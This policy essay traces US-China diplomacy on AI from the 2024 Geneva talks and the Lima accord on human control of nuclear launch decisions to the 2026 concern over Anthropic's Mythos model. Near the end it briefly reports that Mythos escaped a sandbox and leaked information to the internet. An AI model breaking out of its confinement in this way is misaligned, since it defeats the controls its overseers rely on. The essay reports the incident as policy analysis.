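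The Americans who dealt with Beijing disagree about why the Chinese side reacted as it did. Sullivan offers two explanations in the Los Angeles Times. The first is that Chinese officials view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The second is that they were not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans. Chinese companies were mostly using AI in factories and services, so warnings about a system far beyond human ability seemed abstract to officials in Beijing.

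Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Beijing was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He says that Chinese technologists watch the American industry closely, and that China trails because it lacks computing power, not by strategic choice. Another former Biden official, Ryan Fedasiuk, thinks that even the concern China does express about AI safety is a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad".

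Later events give some support to the second of Sullivan's explanations. If Chinese officials had only been bargaining, they should have held out for as long as the chip controls lasted, but Beijing agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026 with the controls still in place. By then the risks had also become easier to believe in. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that a co-founder of Anthropic found similar to his company's. The officials' doubts may also have been tactical, since a government can doubt a danger and still see an advantage in saying so. But these events suggest that evidence about what models can do influenced Beijing at least as much as concessions would have.

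### The readouts side by side

Each government published its summary soon after the meeting. The American summary is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), where PRC means the People's Republic of China. The Chinese wording comes from CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government posted on its English website.

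| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risk | Both sides explained their approaches to AI safety and risk management | Both sides gave their views on AI risks, on governance and on AI's uses for the economy and society |
| International rules | A global consensus on AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | A global framework, with the United Nations as "the main channel" |
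| Complaint | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | "restrictions and repression on China in the field of AI" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Neither side mentioned the other's complaint, nuclear weapons, an emergency line or a date for another meeting. Geopolitechs described the outcome as "very limited consensus" with no agreement.

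Watson did not explain what misuse the Americans had in mind. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) gives some background, including China's vast system of digital surveillance and some US lawmakers' fear that Beijing might back political deepfakes. The article also notes that China, unlike the United States, had passed laws against manipulative AI fakery.

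The Chinese complaint was more specific and had a substantial basis. US export controls on chips were already in force, and in August 2023 Biden had signed an order restricting American investment in the Chinese AI industry. Reuters had also recently reported that the administration planned to keep the best American models from countries such as China and Russia. From Beijing's perspective, the US government was trying to slow down Chinese AI while asking to discuss the dangers of fast AI progress, and it had announced in advance that its own measures were not open to negotiation. A Chinese delegation that did not raise this would have had to justify its silence at home.

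The Americans answer that the controls cover only a narrow range of goods and exist to keep advanced technology from being used against the United States. On this view, trading chips for talks about safety would reward Beijing for doing something in its own interest, and encourage it to demand concessions again next time. Singer says Washington rejected a deal of this sort in 2024 and should reject it again. The argument has force, but while the Americans could refuse to negotiate about chips, they could not stop the Chinese side from talking about them, and they seem to have had no plan for when it did.

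China's preference for the United Nations is also understandable. American officials told reporters before Geneva that they were "in a competition to shape the rules of the road", and they did much of their work on those rules with allies, in forums such as the G7, the group of rich democracies, which China cannot join. Every country has a seat at the UN. Keaten and Chan observe that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States, so China's position served its own interests as well as the principle that every country should take part.

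Beijing has not applied the principle evenly. In the fall of 2023, the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 to ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favor and China abstained. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that China seemed reluctant to give the Assembly a bigger role in military AI, and preferred an expert group in Geneva where any country can block a decision. The dispute is irrelevant to an emergency line, because two governments can agree to warn each other without settling who should write the world's rules for AI.

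Chinese state media presented the talks as a success but faulted the United States. In the China Daily article *Talks open window for cooperation*, Xu and Yang (2024) cited experts who welcomed a new platform for the two countries to learn from each other's experience of governing AI. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), experts said that China was open to cooperation but that American "hegemony" was undermining it.

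### Two resolutions and a visit to Beijing

The two governments cooperated better at the United Nations in New York. In March 2024, before the Geneva talks, the General Assembly had adopted an American resolution on AI for sustainable development by unanimous consent. China agreed to it only after bargaining over the text, and a US official told Breaking Defense that the Americans had "negotiated very hard" with the Chinese. In July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, which the United States backed.

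Both texts dealt with sharing the benefits of AI, on which the two countries disagreed little, and Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. Still, the votes showed that American and Chinese diplomats could negotiate a text on AI line by line and agree on the wording, which they had not tried to do in Geneva.

Sullivan flew to Beijing at the end of August for three days of meetings, including one with Xi. He told reporters that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) went slightly further and described a second round as agreed, but said it would take place "at an appropriate time". The same sentence mentions a video call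 between military commanders, which Sullivan announced as a firm plan. He gave no such assurance about the AI talks.

Wang and Sullivan also continued the dispute from Geneva. Wang urged the United States to end its "suppression" of China in economics, trade and technology. Sullivan defended the restrictions as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and acknowledged afterwards that they had not reached agreement. He had already said in an interview on the plane that Washington would continue to take such measures, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024).

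### The second round that never took place

The two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after Geneva, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter on AI safety in China. Biden and Xi did meet in Peru in November 2024, where they agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The White House listed AI risks among the subjects on which the two governments had worked since Woodside.

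The change of president in Washington explains only part of the gap. RSIS (2024) had warned within a week of Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and Sullivan says the incoming team showed little interest when urged to continue them. But there was also no second round in the eight months Biden had left in office after Geneva. Neither government has said publicly why. The phrase "at an appropriate time" suggests that Beijing was in no hurry, and it had an obvious reason to wait to see who would win the American election in November.

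Shortly after the Geneva meeting, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that the "real verdict" on the talks would be whether they continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. They did not continue, so by this test they failed. Singer also concludes that the talks failed, writing that the meeting produced no meaningful progress because the two sides had come to discuss different things.

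Sullivan disagrees. The 2026 essay admits that the results were insignificant, but what mattered to Sullivan was that the two sides met at all and identified areas of risk that needed more work. The newsletter on Chinese AI safety makes the stronger claim that the Geneva talks "produced" the nuclear agreement later that year. If this were right, the talks would count as a success, since that agreement was the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI and security.

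By Sullivan's account, the negotiation over nuclear weapons began before Woodside, so it was at least six months old when the delegations met in Geneva. The agreement might well have come about without the Geneva talks, though they may have helped. Both sides apparently said there that they feared a nuclear war started by a computer, and negotiators could cite that in their own capitals.

The Geneva talks were a real first contact, though hardly a necessary one, and their value faded because nobody followed them up. An exchange of views is most useful when the same people meet again a few months later and continue where they left off. But the officials dispersed, the American ones left office with Biden, and any areas of risk they had identified stayed in their notes.

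A more specific mandate might have helped. The presidents had asked their officials to talk about AI but set no task or deadline, so each delegation discussed what its government cared about most. If the task had been to write down what counts as an AI emergency and whom to call about it, the Chinese side could still have complained about chips, but this would more clearly have been a digression. Neither government has disclosed any discussion of such a list in Geneva. In May 2026, when the Trump administration took up the idea of a channel, a senior official told reporters that its form was "yet to be determined".

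## The Peru accord of November 2024 on nuclear weapons decisions

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump had won the US election. American and Chinese officials had not held a second round of AI talks since Geneva, but the two presidents agreed on a sentence about who decides to use nuclear weapons. China had never made such a statement before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report on the website of the American public radio station WUTC.

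### One sentence in three versions

The White House wrote that Biden and Xi had "affirmed" a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Its next sentence used softer language about military AI in general, saying that the leaders had stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts the next morning. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) says the presidents "stressed" the need for human control and does not mention military AI. *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account published three and a half hours later, says they "affirmed" the need and adds a sentence on military AI that matches the American one almost phrase for phrase. The match suggests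 that diplomats had agreed on the wording in advance and that each government published its own translation. The choice of verb probably means nothing, since the ministry used both in one morning.

The nuclear sentence is a weaker commitment than it first appears. It does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but all three accounts place it in a paragraph about AI, which makes the intention clear enough. "Maintain" implies that humans are already in control, so the presidents were agreeing to keep an existing arrangement. They also affirmed a need to maintain that control, which is weaker than promising to do so. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, said in November 2026 that governments have found it "relatively easy to disavow" an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not yet made formal commitments to renounce one.

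The phrase "the decision to use" also leaves out the separate decisions to put forces on alert, choose targets in peacetime and end a nuclear exchange. The Biden administration had gone further on its own in October 2022, when it promised in its review of nuclear policy that humans would be involved in decisions both to start and to stop using nuclear weapons.

Some later accounts describe a much broader commitment than the accord contains. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That promise would cover command systems as well as the person who decides. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reads the accord as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch.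 The accord's text covers authorization but not execution, meaning what happens after the order.

### From sensor to launch

In July 2026 China test-fired a missile into the Pacific, its third such test since the 1980s. If American satellites detected a similar launch during a crisis over Taiwan, the information and then the order would have to pass through six steps before any weapon left the ground in reply.

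Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars begin to track the missile. AI software could point the sensors and discard false signals. Analysts then judge whether the launch is a test or an attack, and a program could compare the track with earlier launches and report, say, a 90 percent likelihood of attack. Planners prepare options for the president, and a program could draft these and rank them by their expected results. The president decides whether to launch. A launch order goes to the forces in code, and the crews who receive it check that it is genuine before they launch.

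The Peru sentence clearly reserves the fourth step, the decision, for a person. By implication, it also rules out a machine that fires when nobody has given an order, because no human would have decided to fire. It leaves the other steps open, so AI may watch, interpret, warn and recommend before the decision, and carry and check the order afterwards.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already used broader wording in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a July 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the steps before the decision, and "executing" covers the steps after it.

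| Step | What AI might do | Peru sentence, 2024 | Three-power paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Point satellites, filter signals | Open | Human involvement if the action is critical |
| Warning analysis | Judge whether a launch is an attack | Open | Human involvement |
| Options | Draft and rank responses | Open | Human involvement |
| Decision | Choose to strike | Humans only | Humans only, by implication |
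| Transmission | Route the order and check its source | Open | Human involvement |
| Launch | Fire the weapon | Open, once a human has given the order | Human involvement |

Even the 2022 wording allows AI at every step. It requires that people stay involved in "critical" actions, and governments can argue about which actions those are. But it does bar a state from letting software alone decide that an attack is under way. The Peru sentence allows this as long as a person then chooses the response.

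This matters because a president in such a crisis would have minutes to decide and would know only what the system had reported. If the program had mistaken a test for an attack, the president would still make the decision, but based on a false report that nobody had time to check. Lonergan attributes much of the risk to two nuclear powers' growing use of AI in military decision-making, even if neither ever delegates a launch to a machine. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the text of a speech to Nobel laureates in Italy, he warned that faster processing may weaken human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them.

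Analysts disagree about how far AI has already entered the nuclear decision chain. The commander of US nuclear forces said in October 2024, a month before the Lima accord, that advanced AI gives "decision advantage" and improves deterrence. The current commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Kimball quotes both statements as warnings. Scharre and Depp (2026) are less alarmed in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They find that the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with nuclear uses "clearly taking a back seat", though work continues on AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that militaries are not building AI into nuclear decisions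 at all.

These accounts are compatible if "nuclear decisions" means only the fourth step. Nobody has produced evidence that either country wants a machine to make that decision. The American commanders were describing analysis, which belongs to the earlier steps and which the Peru sentence does not restrict under that reading.

AI might also make those steps safer. Software that recognizes a test launch more reliably than a tired analyst would reduce the chance of a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes uses for AI in planning, in predicting equipment failures and in strengthening human oversight. A ban on AI throughout nuclear command and control would also have ruled out these benefits, which is a good reason for the presidents to have promised less than the newspapers reported.

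Some nuclear risks from AI would remain even if humans controlled every nuclear decision in Washington and Beijing. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers two of them alongside command and control. One is the use of AI in conventional weapons. The other concerns the credibility of a second strike, a country's ability to retaliate after it has been hit. If AI made submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, a government might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them early.

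### Where the wording came from

The idea arose in the United States before China took it up. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that the main nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to hold separate discussions with Russia and China about how AI affects crises. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, traces the statements that followed.

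In June 2022, Britain promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI" and urged others to do the same. The joint paper with France and the United States followed a few weeks later. In it, the three governments promised human control as a long-standing policy, without mentioning AI. The next item on the paper's list is an offer to help create secure communication channels among the capitals of the nuclear states, for crises and other uses. The three governments evidently thought the two measures belonged together. In Lima, the presidents adopted a version of the first, but the crisis channel for AI did not come until 2026.

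The United States then sought support from more states, with mixed success. It dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration on military AI so that more states would join. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that Paul Dean of the State Department said on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

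In September 2024, an international summit on military AI in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the three-power formula on "informing and executing" nearly word for word. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China declined. On the evening of the Lima meeting, a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed and how, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

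In November China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not have to accept the Seoul document's words about informing and executing that decision. China's position on who should decide may never have changed, and the shorter sentence may have left out what it disliked. But the Seoul document covered all military AI, and China gave no public reason for refusing it, so China may have objected to another passage or to joining a text it saw as Western.

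Sullivan's role is known only in outline. He presented the accord to the press and later recalled that it had taken more than a year to negotiate. Neither government has published a draft, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed the final wording or what the Americans first asked for.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* attributes the groundwork for the accord to five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, which Brookings convened with Tsinghua University. This is plausible, since such talks let officials hear an idea several times before anyone has to defend it in public, but Brookings is crediting talks it helped to run. The case for crediting the Geneva talks is weaker. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, a news report from the week of the accord, said that those talks were not believed to have dealt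 with the matter.

### Why this point succeeded

The main reason is probably that neither government had to give anything up. American policy already required a human in nuclear decisions. In China, according to AI Frontiers, only Xi can authorize a launch, as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A leader who has gathered that much power is unlikely to want to hand the decision to a computer or a general. Sullivan said on the day that he did not believe there was an "imminent risk" that anyone would put a machine in charge of nuclear weapons.

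The sentence also required no inspection, which helped the two sides agree. Software is harder to verify than missiles, which satellites can count. An inspector at a command center would have to read its most secret programs, and the operators could change them the next day. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that governments should recognize how hard international limits on AI would be to verify and should manage the risk partly by limiting themselves. An inspection clause would almost certainly have ended the negotiation, given China's reluctance to be open about its forces.

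The sentence also did not mention export controls, which had taken over the Geneva talks. The dispute over chips had not eased by the Lima meeting. Xi told Biden that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave, and Sullivan told reporters that the policy would continue until the end of Biden's term. Yet the two presidents reached their agreement on nuclear weapons at the same meeting, so Beijing's anger about chips did not rule out every agreement on AI. The Americans had offered a conversation in Geneva, which Chinese officials could use to complain, but in Lima there was a finished text to accept or refuse, and refusing to say that humans should control nuclear weapons would have been embarrassing.

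Timing may also have contributed. Biden had two months left in office and wanted to leave something for his successor to build on. The Chinese accounts of the meeting emphasize a smooth transition and Xi's readiness to work with the next administration. Agreeing to a sentence that bound China to nothing new was an easy way to show goodwill, although nobody on the Chinese side has said this was the motive.

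These conditions are hard to meet again. The AI incident channel meets the condition on export controls and needs no inspectors. Unlike the Peru accord, however, it requires each government to reveal information it would rather keep, by reporting accidents in its own laboratories or military units. Both governments gave up nothing by agreeing to the Peru principle, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they will accept such a duty.

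### The case against it and the reply

Critics object first that nobody has defined human control. A leader could decide in peacetime that a computer should fire if it detects certain signs of an attack. A human would have made the decision, perhaps months earlier, but the machine would need no further permission. Or a president could get a single recommendation from a program and have ninety seconds to approve it. Either government could claim that both arrangements respect the Peru accord.

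The Pentagon has used better definitions since 2012. A human "in the loop" must select and authorize specific targets before a weapon can engage them, while a human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. The first definition would exclude the standing order to the computer, but it would do less about the ninety seconds. That is one reason why Saltini and Pan (2024), writing three weeks after Lima, looked for safeguards besides the presence of a person in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. They also noted that the Lima sentence closely echoed the three-power paper of 2022.

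The accord also has no means of checking compliance and no body to develop the principle. VOV World reported that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states still had no active discussions on how to put the principle into practice and no agreed guidelines on AI in nuclear operations. Critics are also right that the accord was easy to affirm, for the same reasons that it succeeded. A promise that prohibits only what nobody intends to do has almost no immediate effect on safety.

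Supporters of the accord mostly concede this but defend it for what it might lead to. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. He wanted to reduce the long-term risk that two countries with large nuclear arsenals and advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement beforehand, call it "a valuable first step" and say much work remains.

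A shared sentence can also serve as a standard. If American intelligence found that the PLA was testing an automated launch system, Washington could now protest in words that Xi had accepted, and Beijing could do the same if the roles were reversed. An officer inside either government who thinks that a contractor's new program takes too much out of human hands can cite the president, which carries more weight than the officer's own concern. Neither use would be visible to the public, so it is hard to say whether either has happened.

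In May 2026, Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal that we could actually do something on AI". That is a generous description, since the two governments made no further agreement on AI for eighteen months. In the same interview, Sullivan said interest in Washington had revived in the previous few weeks, after the alarm over Mythos. The accord did matter as a precedent, because negotiators had no earlier deal with China on AI to show that one was possible. By May 2026, people in the AI industry were advising the Trump administration to seek narrow deals with Beijing on specific risks and to use the nuclear accord as an example, according to two sources in the Los Angeles Times report.

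### What the two governments have done since

When Sullivan was asked in Lima whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would honor the agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not." The Trump administration has kept the principle, though it does not seem to have promised China that it would. In its national report for the NPT conference of May 2026, it committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This repeats the wording of 2022, which goes well beyond what Biden and Xi agreed. The conference ended without a consensus document.

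Congress has legislated on the subject once, in Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* names three of these safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. They belong to the last two steps of the chain, transmission and launch, which the Peru sentence leaves open. Congress welcomed AI in the earlier steps, where the section lists opportunities to strengthen the security of early warning and communication networks and to make planning more efficient.

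The campaign group Encode, which helped to develop the section, describes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. "Policy" is accurate because the section sets out what AI use "should not" do and includes no penalty. Congress was probably not responding to the Lima accord, since the law followed it by only five weeks and Encode describes a long effort with the armed services committees.

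Congress was considering a stricter rule in 2026. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next defense act, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. If the draft passes, the core of the Peru sentence will become binding US law. The draft does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban eight days earlier in a separate bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text would also set up a record of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses in military AI. This record could help an American duty officer explain an incident to Beijing if the Pentagon let people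 outside it see the record.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on these annual defense acts, reported in July that negotiations over the new one were under way. It also describes pressure in the opposite direction. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the degree to which a system does what its makers intend. The memorandum did not single out nuclear forces, but a department that follows this rule will tend to introduce AI quickly wherever no law forbids it. Neither section 1638 nor the Peru sentence forbids it in warning or planning.

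China has said less. The Arms Control Association lists two Chinese statements, the Peru sentence and a passage in a November 2025 government white paper on arms control. The white paper calls it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems remain under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions. This covers more weapons than the Peru sentence but is vaguer about what a person must do, since somebody can be responsible for a decision without having made it. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the Chinese government wrote that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan reads as an echo of the Peru sentence. Beijing has not published a rule for its own nuclear forces comparable to section 1638, but it publishes so little about those forces that this is weak evidence about what its internal rules require.

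Other nuclear states have moved toward the same position. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear state to endorse the principle. Russia has also objected to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The objection may be self-serving, but the Peru text illustrates the problem of relying on undefined terms.

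### Proposals to build on it

The most direct way to extend the Peru accord would be for China to join the United States in adopting the 2022 wording, so that both governments promised human involvement in informing and executing a nuclear decision as well as in making it. The United States would give up nothing, since it repeated that wording in May 2026. But China declined the same wording in Seoul, and it covers steps where AI is already useful. The Peru sentence was easy to agree to because nobody planned to do what it ruled out, and that would no longer be the case.

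Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting would reach further into the chain of nuclear decisions, but it would bind only the United States. A government that adopts such a limit alone avoids the problem of verification, because it does not rely on anyone else to keep the rule. It also has no assurance that its rival is doing the same, and critics in Congress could call the limit a gift to China. The American ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons is easier to defend because no general is asking for that capability.

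Two experts, one American and one Chinese, offered a joint proposal shortly before the September summit. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents it as a set of steps that the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) says it extends the Peru principle to other military uses of AI. The proposal opens with the danger that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge what the other government has done. The Peru principle would keep a person in charge of the response, but that person would need someone in the other capital to answer a call to learn whether the interference was an attack or an accident. Trump and Xi took up the wider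 question of military AI in Shenzhen that November, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how their pledge will work.

Perry World House began a project in November 2026 to find further measures that Beijing might accept. Its premise is that AI may now be the easiest way to begin nuclear diplomacy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor, while worry about AI has given governments a reason to talk. The center thinks an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years because armed forces are slow to absorb new tools. It therefore considers the usual objection, that the technology changes too fast for any agreement to keep up, overstated. It adds that because the technology is largely commercial, the methods for testing it are partly public,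 so negotiators could refer to them without revealing a secret program.

The point about testing seems the more promising of the two. Each government could tell the other how it tests warning software before relying on it, for instance how often the software must correctly recognize a harmless launch. It would not have to reveal the software. The other side could not confirm the answer, but it would learn what kinds of error its rival worries about. That would help it know what to say first if it had to call and explain that a missile over the Pacific was only a test.

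## The return to talks before the Beijing summit of May 2026

The Biden administration left its successor the nuclear accord and a dialogue on AI that had met once. In January 2025, Sullivan said that "intense competition does require intense diplomacy" and urged the incoming team to keep an "open channel of communication" with Beijing, though he was speaking about relations with China in general (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Sullivan says he also told Trump's advisers during the transition to pick up the AI dialogue, but found their view "far more laissez-faire". They took up the idea in the spring of 2026, after an American company built a model that alarmed the US Treasury.

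### A year without talks

Sullivan is the only source for that exchange, but the public record is consistent with his account. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, an April 2025 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, says the administration had not indicated whether it would continue AI talks with China. The paper describes a new policy of promoting innovation and keeping regulation from holding the industry back. It also says Vice President JD Vance's remarks at an AI summit in Paris suggested that Washington might move away from multilateral governance.

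Washington's attitude to regulation helps explain why it dropped the talks with China. Officials who see safety rules mainly as a burden on American companies have little reason to discuss them with China, especially when the last Chinese delegation had kept bringing up chips. A distaste for large international forums does not explain the decision, because the talks involved only two governments.

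Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and paused their trade war. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal gives tonnages for soybeans and lists concessions on rare earths, fentanyl ingredients and tariffs. It includes a Chinese promise to end retaliation against American semiconductor makers, but it does not mention AI. The presidents may still have discussed AI. The White House also left the subject out of its summary of the Beijing summit in May 2026, although both governments say it came up there. The omission suggests only that the White House had no result on AI that it wanted to advertise.

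In a January 2026 essay, Sullivan argued that meetings of outside experts were no substitute for direct talks between governments, and called for "sustained, senior-level diplomacy on AI risks". He warned against copying nuclear arms control too closely, because verification is difficult, the same model can be used for medicine or a weapons program, and competing private companies build the technology in the United States. There is no sign that the essay changed minds in the administration.

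### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was nonetheless unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, mistakes in a program that let an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend. Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). In one test, Anthropic's security team compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

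ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, an article in a China and technology newsletter, adds that the model found and fixed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an audio and video software library. The model also escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky programs, and leaked information to the open internet. The escape and leak were a small example of what an AI incident channel might be used to report.

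According to Anthropic, some of these abilities came from general improvements in the model rather than deliberate training. This matters for diplomacy because it suggests that any developer who builds a better general model may also get a better hacking tool, even without intending to. Singer expected Chinese models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave about a dozen large companies access, so that they could repair important systems before others had similar models. The companies included Amazon, Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing.

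### Why the Treasury took alarm

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that their stability matters to the whole financial system. Banks depend on the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so a single unknown flaw could expose many of them at once.

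People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system and was unrelated to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. The dispute makes the alarm more believable, because it gave the administration little reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's product. Canadian banks and regulators met about Mythos the same week.

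The Treasury then worked with the 11 largest banks to fix their vulnerabilities and planned to do the same with smaller ones (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent also advised the government internally to review future models before their release. After protests from Silicon Valley, the White House assured companies that submitting a model would be strictly voluntary, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Washington was therefore preparing to discuss the safety of the most powerful models with China without the power to make its own companies submit theirs for testing.

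### Esteem and anxiety in China

Chinese technologists mostly believed what Anthropic said about Mythos. ChinaTalk describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as slightly grudging respect, even though some there call Claude the "anti-China AI" because of the hostile views of Anthropic's chief executive. One anonymous security researcher said that, if the claims were true, half the people in the field "should just jump into a river". The researcher admitted to exaggerating, but said that a serious cyberattack used to take skilled people months of work and that a model like this would let amateurs try.

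China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried about Chinese companies' exclusion from Project Glasswing, whose members could learn of a software flaw and fix it quickly. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws. Chinese companies would have to find those flaws themselves, and their systems would stay exposed in the meantime.

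That spring, at a closed Track II meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the model, and they refused. Telecom Live's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarizes a New York Times report, says that the request alarmed the US National Security Council and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. No Chinese official has confirmed that Beijing approved it. The request could have been an attempt to obtain a cyberweapon or to protect Chinese networks from one, since the same access would have served both purposes.

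By June, Li (2026) had called Project Glasswing "an exclusive AI club" in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* and warned of grave threats to China's national security if the country were cut off from advanced models and computing power. Li, who works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, concluded that China needed its own technology. Investors seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company that had never taken outside money, raised $7.4 billion. Yang, Liu and Osawa report, citing three people familiar with its chief executive's thinking, that Mythos prompted the company to accept outside investment.

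Mythos alarmed both governments, but for different reasons. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists would get hold of a model like it. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, published shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, reported that Chinese officials feared the United States would use Mythos itself against them. A warning line might ease both fears, but it would not give Chinese companies the repairs they were missing.

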